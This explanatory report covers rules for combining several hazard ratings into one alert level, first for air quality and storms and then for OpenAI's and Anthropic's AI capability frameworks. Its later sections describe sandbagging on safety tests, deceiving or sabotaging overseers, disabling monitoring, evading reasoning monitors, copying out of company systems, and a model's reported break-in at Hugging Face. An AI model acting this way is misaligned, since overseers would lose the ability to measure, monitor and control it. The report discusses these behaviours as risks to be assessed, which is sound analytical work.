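CERT/CC treats SSVC as a complement to CVSS. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* rebuilds the six groupings as decision tables that give a rating such as "High" or "Critical" instead of a numerical score. Omitting the score loses detail within each rating but avoids suggesting that a vulnerability scored 7.3 is reliably worse than one scored 7.1.

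### Filling and checking a table

A designer can fill a table without judging every cell separately:

1. Define each step so that two people would give a case the same score. "More than 150 mm in 24 hours" works better than "severe". State whether the lowest step includes zero.
2. Decide which dimensions are parallel hazards and which are joint factors. For parallel hazards, give every cell with one unacceptable score an unacceptable level. For joint factors, a low score on one may justify a low level.
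3. Judge a few cells in the middle of the table and extend each judgement to its neighbours. With four dimensions scored from 1 to 4, calling (2, 2, 2, 2) "High" also makes every cell with no score below 2 at least "High", which settles 81 cells as a minimum.
4. Run the earlier tests for order, eclipsing and ambiguity. If the table multiplies likelihood by severity, also look for red cells next to green ones.
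5. Give real past cases to people who did not fill in the table and ask them for a level before they see its answer. Where they disagree with it, record the reason for keeping or changing the entry.
6. Once the table is in use, compare its levels with what happened and count the misses and false alarms at each boundary.

The size of the table limits this method. With four steps per dimension, two dimensions need 16 cells, four need 256 (4⁴), and six need 4,096. Few committees could justify each of 256 entries separately, so most would extend a few judgements to the rest or use a formula instead.

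Grouping the dimensions first, as CVSS does, reduces the work. A designer could split four dimensions into two pairs, use a 16-cell table for each pair to give it a step from 1 to 4, and combine the two steps in a third table. That takes 48 entries instead of 256, and the result is order-preserving if each of the three tables is. But the final table uses only the step for each pair. If the first table gives both (4, 1) and (2, 3) a 3, they must lead to the same level whenever the other two scores are the same, even if one of those scores makes (4, 1) far more dangerous than (2, 3).

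## Showing which hazard set the level

Someone with asthma who sees an orange alert may need to know whether particles or ozone caused it. One test that works under every combining rule is to lower one hazard's rating by one step, leave the others unchanged, and see whether the alert level falls. If it does, that hazard is a driver. If lowering any single rating doesn't reduce the level, the next step is to lower two together, then three. The smallest group that brings the level down is the joint driver.

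### The test under each rule

Suppose four dimensions are each scored from 1 to 4, and there are four alert levels. Under the worst-hazard rule, (4, 2, 1, 1) is at level 4. Lowering the first score to 3 lowers the level to 3, while lowering the second changes nothing, so the first dimension is the driver. In (4, 4, 1, 1), lowering only one of the 4s leaves the level at 4, so the first two dimensions are joint drivers.

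Whether two hazards tie depends on the size of a step. In the city with US sub-indices of 132 for particles, 115 for ozone and 41 for nitrogen dioxide, particles are the driver if a step is one index point, because lowering them by one point lowers the index to 131. If a step is one colour, particles and ozone are joint drivers, because ozone alone would keep the city orange.

Measurement error can also change which hazard is named as the driver. Suppose the true sub-indices are 122 for ozone and 120 for particles, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The city would then name the wrong pollutant about 44% of the time.

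The driver is harder to identify when a rule raises the level because hazards coincide. On the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, Hurricane Florence was in Category 1 for wind, 4 for surge and 5 for rain, and its final category was 5. Rain and surge were joint drivers, because lowering either one alone by one category would not have changed the result. If rain had been in Category 4, it would have shared that category with surge, and the scale would have raised the storm to 5.

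When the scores are summed, the test mostly measures how close the total is to the edge of a band. With the bands 4–7, 8–10, 11–13 and 14–16, the profile (4, 2, 1, 1) totals 8, the lowest total in level 2. Lowering either of the first two scores by one point brings it to level 1, so both hazards pass, even though one score is twice the other. The profile (4, 3, 1, 1) totals 9, so lowering just one of those scores by a point leaves it in level 2, and neither hazard passes.

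Shares describe a sum better. The share of dimension i is:

wᵢsᵢ / (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

In the worked reading for Canada's index, ozone contributed 40% of the added risk of death, nitrogen dioxide 39% and particles 21%. The unrounded index was 6.58, which rounds to 7, or High. Removing 1 ppb of nitrogen dioxide would lower it to 6.49, which rounds to 6, or Moderate. Removing 1 ppb of ozone would lower it only to 6.52, which is still High. Only nitrogen dioxide therefore passes the test, although ozone has the larger share.

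A dimension's share of the total is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero. The Canadian index has one because its terms are added risks. On a scale from 1 to 4, the first dimension of the profile (4, 2, 1, 1) makes up half the total. On a scale from 0 to 3, the same profile would be (3, 1, 0, 0), and the first dimension would make up three-quarters.

When a rule multiplies the scores, the two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose level 2 starts at a product of 5 and the scores are (4, 2, 1, 1), which multiply to 8. Lowering the first score by one gives 6, which is still level 2, but lowering the second by one gives 4, which is level 1. The second dimension is the driver because going from 2 to 1 halves the product, while going from 4 to 3 cuts it by only a quarter.

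Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the share of dimension i is log sᵢ divided by the sum of all the logarithms. Log 4 is twice log 2, and log 1 is zero, so the dimension that scored 4 has a share of 67%, the one that scored 2 has 33%, and any that scored 1 has none. The shares explain why the product is high, while the test finds the fewest steps that would bring it down, counting all steps as equal.

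For real quantities, these shares depend on the units, because €500,000 is also €0.5 million and the logarithm of 0.5 is negative. Comparing two situations avoids this problem. If the chance of a flood at a warehouse rises from 1% to 2% and the damage rises from €400,000 to €500,000, the expected loss becomes 2.5 times as large. In any currency, the higher chance accounts for log 2 / log 2.5, or 76%, of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

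To find the driver in a lookup table, the designer has to compare each cell with its neighbours one step down. In Cox's valid 3×3 grid, a hazard with high probability and medium severity is yellow. Lowering the probability one step leaves it yellow, but lowering the severity makes it green, so severity is the driver even though probability has the higher score. In the centre cell, lowering either one makes the hazard green, so both are drivers.

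If a level requires every condition at once, each condition is a driver, because losing any one of them ends the level. The famine rule allows weaker evidence for one of its three conditions. When analysts have clear evidence for all three, downgrading any one to "probably met" leaves the area in Famine, so no single condition is a driver by that test. When they have clear evidence for only two and judge the third likely, weakening the evidence for any of the three removes the classification.

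| Rule | Profile or cell | Passes alone | Joint driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (4, 2, 1, 1) | First | |
| Maximum | (4, 4, 1, 1) | None | First and second |
| Sum, total at the bottom of a band | (4, 2, 1, 1) | First and second | |
| Sum, total one point higher | (4, 3, 1, 1) | None | First and second |
| Product, level 2 from 5 | (4, 2, 1, 1) | Second | |
| Cox's grid | High probability, medium severity | Severity | |
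| All conditions required | (4, 4, 4, 4) for level 4 | All four | |

### Naming the main hazard

The shortest way to show which hazard set the level is to add a few words to the alert. The model report in eCFR is a single sentence that gives the city's index and category and adds "due to ozone". In the same worked example, coarse particles score 128, also above 100, but the sentence doesn't mention them. A sample newspaper report in older guidance from EPA (2012) gives Raleigh, North Carolina, an index of 66 and names the main pollutant as "Particulate Matter". Readers can't tell from this whether the particles were fine or coarse, although the index scores the two separately.

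The pollutant's name matters because different pollutants endanger different people. When EPA revised the index in 1999, some commenters wanted to call the orange category "unhealthy for children and other sensitive groups". The agency refused because children are a sensitive group for ozone and fine particles but not for carbon monoxide, which mainly threatens people with heart disease. It agreed that the public wouldn't know healthy children could be at risk, so it required reports of index values above 100 to describe the sensitive group for that pollutant. Agencies can find the current groups in AirNow's *Technical Assistance Document for the Reporting of Daily Air Quality*, which EPA updated in May 2026.

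The same reasoning supports naming every pollutant with an index value above 100. EPA wrote that advising all the affected sensitive groups "clearly improves public health protection", but it only encouraged agencies to report the other pollutants' values.

### Publishing the whole profile

Software security teams often receive the whole profile, because a CVSS score usually comes with a vector string that abbreviates the rating on each question. For example, "AV:N" means that an attacker can work over a network, and "PR:N" means that the attacker needs no privileges. Readers can use the string to recalculate the score or run the driver test themselves. The top step for ease of attack requires three particular answers. Changing any one of them takes the flaw out of that step, so all three are drivers of that part of the score.

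A string of codes would be of little use in a public warning. Even specialists need to know the combining rule to understand how a profile led to the level.

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, by Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), proposes a stricter standard for scores that summarise several risks of an AI model. Such a score should come with an explanation of how each component contributed to it and, depending on the reader's expertise, may also need examples of good and bad values and suggestions for improvement. When the score is a sum, giving each hazard's share of the total meets the first requirement. Shares don't suit the worst-hazard rule, because a hazard just below the highest contributes nothing to the result but would set the level if the highest one fell.

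### Separate scales

Publishers can also avoid the problem by not combining the hazards. NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, rates space weather on three scales, one each for geomagnetic storms, solar radiation storms and radio blackouts. According to NOAA's National Weather Service, the scales link each kind of event to its likely effects on technology. A severe geomagnetic storm and a minor radio blackout therefore get separate ratings, with no overall level.

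Separate scales work well when different users are concerned with different hazards. A power grid operator mainly needs the geomagnetic scale, and an airline that depends on long-distance radio needs the radio blackout scale. A government office deciding whether to call in extra staff for any of the three hazards still needs a combining rule, which it would have to choose itself.

The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which NOAA asked to help revise the scales, says that the users and their needs have grown and changed over 25 years. The institute describes the review as covering all three scales as separate measures.

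### Adding a measure of unevenness

A publisher that wants to keep a weighted average can report how unevenly the risk is spread. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, do this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as filling in web forms. Their framework scores a planned action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, in each context where the dimension applies. With scores sᵢ, weights wᵢ and weighted mean m, it reports:

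Overall score = 100 × m

Variance σ² = Σwᵢ(sᵢ − m)² / Σwᵢ

Concentration = 200 × σ

The standard deviation σ of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so concentration runs from 0 to 100. The table applies the formulas to three invented actions with equal weights.

| Scores | Overall score | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 27.5 | 9 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 27.5 | 61 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 62.5 | 61 |

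The concentration distinguishes the diffuse risk in the top row from the concentrated risk in the middle row, which the average can't do. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the score is low and the variance is high. But under their sample thresholds, any action scoring below 30 is approved automatically, so the middle action would go ahead unless a separate rule used the variance. Reporting that a risk is concentrated doesn't undo eclipsing if the decision still depends on the average.

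Concentration also doesn't show which dimension raised the score, since (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would give the same 61. It can't distinguish one dangerous dimension from one safe one either, as the bottom row shows. AURA therefore includes charts of each dimension's share and a list of the highest-scoring dimensions. In a worked example, an agent wants to create an account on an untrusted website. The overall score is 58 and the variance is 0.07, which gives a concentration of about 53. The output lists consent at 0.80, autonomy at 0.72 and reversibility at 0.55. The agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user before it continues, and the reason for these safeguards is clearer from the list than from the variance.

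### Whether readers use the named cause

Much of the research on air quality indices concerns whether people know about them and follow their advice. For *What drives parents' use of air quality indexes during wildfire smoke events* (2025), Slavik, Chapman and colleagues surveyed 2,100 parents online in July and August 2023, about a quarter of them in each of California, Oregon, Washington and British Columbia. They asked parents whether they knew where to find the index, how often they checked it in wildfire season, and whether they followed its advice about outdoor activity. The answers don't show whether parents noticed which pollutant the report named.

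The answers were also self-reported, and the sample probably overrepresents careful readers. Of 3,995 eligible people who opened the survey, the researchers kept only those who gave complete answers, passed two attention checks and didn't rush. Naming the pollutant also can't help people who never see the report, and Slavik and colleagues cite a study of more than 12,000 US adults in which nearly half were unfamiliar with the index.

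In the hurricane experiment by Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, people who saw a category for each hazard were much better at identifying the main one than people who saw the same measurements but only a wind category. Readers seem to need the hazards on a common scale before they can compare them. But the separate categories didn't consistently make people more willing to evacuate, so recognising the main hazard may not lead people to act on it.

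A direct test would give two groups the same orange alert, name the pollutant for only one group, and ask everyone which people should stay indoors. Comparing their answers with the official sensitive groups would show whether naming the pollutant helped.

### A minimum report

A short alert can contain enough to explain the level. For the city in the earlier example, it might read: "Orange, 132. Driver: fine particles. Runner-up: ozone, 115, also orange. Not measured: sulphur dioxide."

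When particles set the alert level and ozone ranks second, showing both lets people sensitive to ozone see that the alert concerns them too. It also lets officials see how much they can gain by reducing particles alone. If the gap between the two is smaller than the likely measurement error, the publisher should name both as drivers. When the alert level is based on a sum, showing the two largest shares serves the same purposes.

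When a rule requires every condition to be met, the most useful detail to publish with the level is which condition is keeping it from going higher. The publisher can find this by raising one dimension by a step and checking whether the level rises. In a region just short of Famine, this would show aid agencies whether the missing condition is hunger, malnutrition or deaths.

An alert should list any hazard that wasn't measured, because readers may otherwise assume that hazard is safe. If the level is the maximum or the sum of the hazard scores, a missing score could only raise it, so the publisher can say "at least orange". If the level is an average, the missing score could raise or lower it. If a level requires every condition to be met, one missing measurement rules that level out unless analysts may use their judgement, in which case the report should state which condition they inferred.

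## How AI developers' frameworks treat several capability domains

An AI model that can break into computer networks may be little help in making a nerve agent. Companies that build the most advanced models therefore test each one in several domains, and some publish a framework saying what they will do if they find a dangerous ability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both rewritten their frameworks since 2023, changing how they combine results from different domains.

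### One dangerous category is enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes acquiring resources and doing AI research without human help. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, first without safeguards and then with them. For the first rating, testers would use versions of the model tuned for each kind of misuse, so the rating reflected the worst known case.

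OpenAI attached three commitments to these ratings:

1. If any category reached high without safeguards, it would tighten security to stop anyone from stealing the model.
2. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below.
3. It would continue developing a model only if its score with safeguards was high or below.

The second and third commitments refer to a single "score" for each model, which must be the highest of its four category scores, because OpenAI explains both commitments by describing what happens when a model reaches a level in "any" category. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary of the framework, likewise defines a model's score as "its highest risk level in any category".

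If the four levels are numbered from 1 to 4, b₁ to b₄ are the ratings without safeguards and a₁ to a₄ are the ratings with them, the commitments are:

Tighten security if max(b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄) ≥ 3

Release only if max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) ≤ 2

Continue development only if max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) ≤ 3

OpenAI's framework uses the worst-hazard rule, although its sample scorecard has no row for an overall level. The scorecard has rows for the four categories and for "unknown unknowns", and columns for the ratings without and with safeguards. In the sample, persuasion and autonomy are medium without safeguards, and everything is low with them. Readers have to find the highest rating with safeguards themselves to see that OpenAI could release the model.

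The next table applies the second and third commitments to four invented models.

| Ratings with safeguards | Highest | Average (1 to 4) | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium in all four | Medium | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| High in one, low in three | High | 1.5 | Blocked | Allowed |
| High in all four | High | 3 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Critical in one, low in three | Critical | 1.75 | Blocked | Blocked |

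An average would have ranked the second and fourth models as safer than the first, which is the only one OpenAI could release.

### Why OpenAI kept the categories apart

OpenAI's first reason for separate categories was that abilities in different domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate. It therefore chose to act when any category rose "rather than only when they all increase together", and described this as erring on the side of safety. Waiting for all categories to rise resembles the rule for declaring a famine, which requires every condition to be met at once. A model with critical hacking ability but poor persuasive skills would not have triggered any action under that rule.

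The other two reasons were practical. Specialists could design tests for their own field, and OpenAI could choose safeguards for the particular danger instead of restricting the whole model.

In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, a newly trained model scores high in persuasion. OpenAI holds back its release until safeguards reduce the persuasion score to medium, and it protects the model from groups likely to want that ability, such as foreign disinformation groups. The highest score alone is enough to stop the release, but OpenAI has to know that it came from persuasion before it can choose the safeguards.

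The worst-hazard rule also applies within each category. A model was rated critical for CBRN threats if it could do any one of three things: help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone create a known one, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, complete the full production cycle without human intervention. A model was rated low in cybersecurity only if any meaningful help it gave with attacks was limited to tasks other than programming and it couldn't carry out parts of an attack itself.

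The rule had no way to raise the level when two categories were dangerous in combination. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were "not necessarily independent and are likely to interact with each other", and said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency. Under its definitions, a model rated medium in persuasion could significantly help people who send targeted scam emails, and one rated medium in cybersecurity could more than double an attacker's productivity on key tasks. An attacker using a model rated medium in both could trick an employee into giving up a password and then move through the company's network faster. OpenAI would still rate that model medium overall and could release it.

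Some of the level definitions combined capabilities from more than one domain. For example, OpenAI would rate autonomy as critical if a model could copy itself out of the company's systems under the security in place at the time, which probably takes hacking skill as well as autonomy. OpenAI also called its estimates of the levels "speculative", so a careful rule for combining them might have suggested more precision than the ratings had.

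### Two thresholds in three categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four categories with three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in OpenAI's decisions. Each category now has two thresholds. High means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

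The same label leads to different safeguards in each category.

| Category | What reaches High | Safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help that lets people with basic technical training create known threats | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; protection against misuse in outside release; protection against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
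| AI self-improvement | The equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |

A misaligned model is one that causes harm on its own rather than at a malicious user's request. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

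A shared definition of High makes the categories easier to compare, much as legal limits do for pollutants. But OpenAI justifies the self-improvement threshold differently from the other two. In biology and cybersecurity, High means that attacks may become more likely or more numerous, while in self-improvement it is mainly an early milestone, by which OpenAI should have made significant progress on the security and research it will need at Critical. An overall level of High would treat the milestone as equal to the more immediate dangers.

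OpenAI applies a form of the worst-hazard rule when deciding whether to release a model, though it doesn't calculate a combined level. A model that crosses High in two categories needs adequate safeguards for both, so failing in one blocks its release. In 2023, safeguards lowered a model's score, but under the 2025 framework the capability can stay at High, and OpenAI considers whether the safeguards reduce the associated risk enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses this and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The group uses both test results and "holistic judgment" to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, so nobody could reproduce the decision from the scores alone.

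The framework also allows OpenAI to relax safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only "in that capability area", and only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Because the categories are separate, a competitor's weak protection against hacking gives OpenAI no reason to relax its protection against biological weapons.

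### What happened to the other categories

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and said it would manage that risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. To qualify for tracking, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet these criteria.

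With a worst-hazard rule, removing a category can lower the result but never raise it. If a model rated high in persuasion even with safeguards, and low in everything else, OpenAI's 2023 framework would have blocked its release. The 2025 framework, which dropped the persuasion category, wouldn't, though another OpenAI policy might. The choice of categories can therefore change a decision as much as the choice of combining rule.

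Five other risks became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't track in the same way. Three of them are better described as joint factors than as separate hazards:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as a whole cyberattack. If a model is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI's proposed response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.
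- Undermining safeguards covers deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model, or sabotaging their controls. In a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category, the case for its safeguards has to hold up despite this ability.
- Sandbagging means performing differently in safety tests than in real use. OpenAI's proposed response is to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

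A model that hides its abilities, which is called sandbagging, can be dangerous in every category and still score low in all of them. The highest of those scores is still low, so no combining rule can correct for sandbagging.

OpenAI describes another interaction under cybersecurity. A model that could bypass its technical controls and also act independently for long periods could damage the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". For example, OpenAI might rely on monitoring to stop a model rated High in biology from helping with weapons. If the model learns to disable the monitoring, the biological risk increases even though the model's knowledge of biology hasn't changed.

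### Tiers for regulators

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. It serves as OpenAI's framework under a California law on frontier AI and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it.

The Frontier Governance Framework covers the four risks that Emmerson and colleagues grade on their dashboard: cyber attacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

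Three of the four risks each have their own scale from Tier 1 to Tier 3. In cybersecurity and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Manipulation has no tiers because OpenAI considers its methods for assessing that risk too new and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI doesn't combine the tiers into an overall tier. It reviews the tier for each risk, considers the likely scale and probability of harm with safeguards in place, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Taking the highest tier would give only a minimum for the overall tier, because one of the four risks has no score.

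For loss of control, it is also unclear how to combine abilities within a tier. At Tier 2, a model is broadly equivalent to a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts and is even harder to monitor. A model with Tier 3 skills that was still easy to monitor would be at Tier 3 if either ability were enough, but at a lower tier if both were necessary. The description of Tier 3 for cyber attacks has "OR" between its two abilities, so either is enough. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement, so it may still clarify the rule.

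OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. But testing more domains gives inconclusive results more chances to trigger extra safeguards, just as testing more hazards produces more false alarms.

### Capability and risk

A tier describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on who can use the model and how. Two models could both be at Tier 2 for cyber attacks, but if anybody could use the first and only 50 vetted security teams could use the second, the first would probably pose a much greater risk.

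In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers' practices with established standards. They give priority to an international safety guide that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. They sort the problems they find into three kinds: experts disagree on the science, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or developers fail to carry out something everyone already accepts.

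They write that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other systems it interacts with. Domain scores, and any tier based on them, can therefore become outdated when a customer connects the model to new software, even if the model itself stays the same. OpenAI partly accounts for this by treating a single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do.

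Ziosi and colleagues also mention a typical safety goal, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Like a worst-hazard rule, it applies to each failure separately. A system could therefore meet the goal even if two failures, each harmless alone, would be deadly together.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Early versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, centered on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of security and release requirements. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in an online archive of AI policies, the October 2024 version required ASL-2 safeguards for the models Anthropic had at the time. Models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or doing AI research autonomously, would need ASL-3 safeguards.

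Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with ASL-2 safeguards if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place. A model's safety level therefore depended on whichever ability required the strictest safeguards, and the label "ASL-3" didn't show whether that ability was in weapons or AI research.

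Anthropic had already begun to separate the domains and their safeguards. According to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the October 2024 policy had two ASL-3 standards, one for security and one for deployment, and reaching a threshold could require either. In March 2025, the company added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It also split its AI research threshold into a lower one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

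When a model crossed the lower research threshold, Anthropic had to identify in writing the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. A single safety level for the whole model would not have shown that Anthropic's doubt was about research ability in particular.

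Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It introduced Risk Reports, which estimate risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. The main sections of version 3.4 (2026) cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, the Risk Reports and governance. Its contents page mentions ASLs only in the title of an appendix, "Notes on ASLs".

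Anthropic still has separate thresholds for different domains and has revised them one at a time. Version 3.1 of its framework clarified the threshold for AI research, and version 3.3 changed the one for new chemical and biological weapons.

The Risk Reports also require a way to combine risks across models. If five models each have an independent 1% chance of contributing to a disaster in a year, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%, by the same calculation as for false alarms. A report that gave only the riskiest model's figure would put the combined risk at 1%.

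### A threshold crossed by a company

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research but that its newest model had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company reported the decision about itself on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

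Zinner argues that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic's definition of the threshold supports this, because it requires AI to double the overall pace at which AI capabilities improve, for example by fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Doubling the productivity of its researchers isn't enough. The pace of progress depends on many models, as well as on people and computing power, so it is hard to attribute to one model.

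An overall level for Mythos 5.2 is difficult to define. If the level covered only the model's own abilities, it would leave out a danger Anthropic has already recognised. If it included the company's rate of progress, every model Anthropic released that month would get the same high rating for research, including small models that contributed nothing to that progress.

Anthropic may add another requirement in this domain. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, before the November decision, the company was considering a policy change to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

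### What "Critical" would have hidden about Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its first model to do so in any category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

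OpenAI tracks three categories, each of which can be below High, at High or at Critical, so there are 3³ = 27 possible profiles. If OpenAI had published only an overall level of Critical, readers would know only that at least one category was Critical, which is true of 19 profiles. Naming cybersecurity as Critical would reduce these to nine, and giving the level for all three categories would leave one.

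An alert that doesn't name the capability domain leaves it unclear who needs to act. A cybersecurity warning concerns companies that write software or run important networks, while a Critical rating in biology would concern public health agencies. Under the 2025 framework, that biology rating would also require OpenAI to contribute to better pandemic preparedness.

An overall level would also hide later changes. If Astra's successor were Critical in both cybersecurity and biology, the overall level would still be Critical.

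In August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra might be Critical, it put many Astra-related and cyber-related research projects on hold until they met a stricter security standard. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding successful actions. Naming the domain helped OpenAI choose which projects to stop, but the disruption also affected work outside that domain.

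OpenAI took the general measures in response to both Astra and a break-in by another of its models into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. In the 2025 version, it had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

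### Combining the safeguards

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new reviews at three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether "the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The protections include isolated test environments, monitoring, and training the model to behave as intended. Harm occurs only if every layer of protection fails, so protections combine differently from parallel hazards. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, only 0.1% of those actions get past all three when the failures are independent, but 10% do when the same trick defeats every layer.

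Safeguards are less likely to fail independently when a model is capable, since it may learn both to deceive its monitors and to escape its test environment. OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to search for ways out of its research systems. It also writes that the Hugging Face incident showed why isolation shouldn't be the only protection. A release decision may therefore need one rule for combining dangers and another for combining safeguards.

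### A proposal for one general scale

OpenAI has also proposed limits based on a more general measure of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Whenever a model was about to pass a set limit, the company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that if a system's abilities went far beyond what people could understand, people could lose control of it even if it shared their intentions.

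They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

This is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a lower figure means better predictions. Models predict pieces of words rather than whole words, but the calculation is the same.

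Perplexity averages over the whole text, so it can hide a large improvement in one domain. Suppose a model gives every word a probability of 0.1, so its perplexity is 10. A new version gives a probability of 0.2 to the 1% of words that come from microbiology papers and is otherwise unchanged. Its perplexity falls only to 10 × 2^(−0.01), or about 9.93. Developers would need the other evaluations to find out what had changed.

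A general measure may still help developers decide when to test. OpenAI's 2023 framework required new evaluations in every category after a major breakthrough in algorithms, or whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. A change in perplexity could also trigger testing, and the results in each domain would then determine which safeguards the model needs.

Perplexity would be a poor basis for rules that cover several companies. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

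## Choosing a rule for AI capability thresholds

Suppose an AI developer tests its models in four domains: biology and chemistry, cyber, AI research, and manipulation. It scores each domain from 0 to 3. A 0 means no meaningful help with anything dangerous, and a 1 means some help, but not enough to cross any capability threshold. At 2 the model has crossed the domain's lower threshold, and at 3 it has crossed the upper one. Two invented models have these profiles, with the domains in the order above:

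P = (1, 3, 1, 1)

Q = (2, 2, 2, 2)

P has crossed the upper threshold in cyber and no threshold anywhere else. Q has crossed the lower threshold in every domain.

| Rule | P | Q | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 2 | P |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2 | Q |
| Product | 3 | 16 | Q |

### Running the four tests

All three rules pass the weak form of the order test. The maximum fails the strict form because P would stay at 3 if its biology score rose to 2. The product fails it more seriously because this scale includes 0. A model with scores of (0, 3, 3, 3) gets a product of 0, the same as a model with no dangerous abilities.

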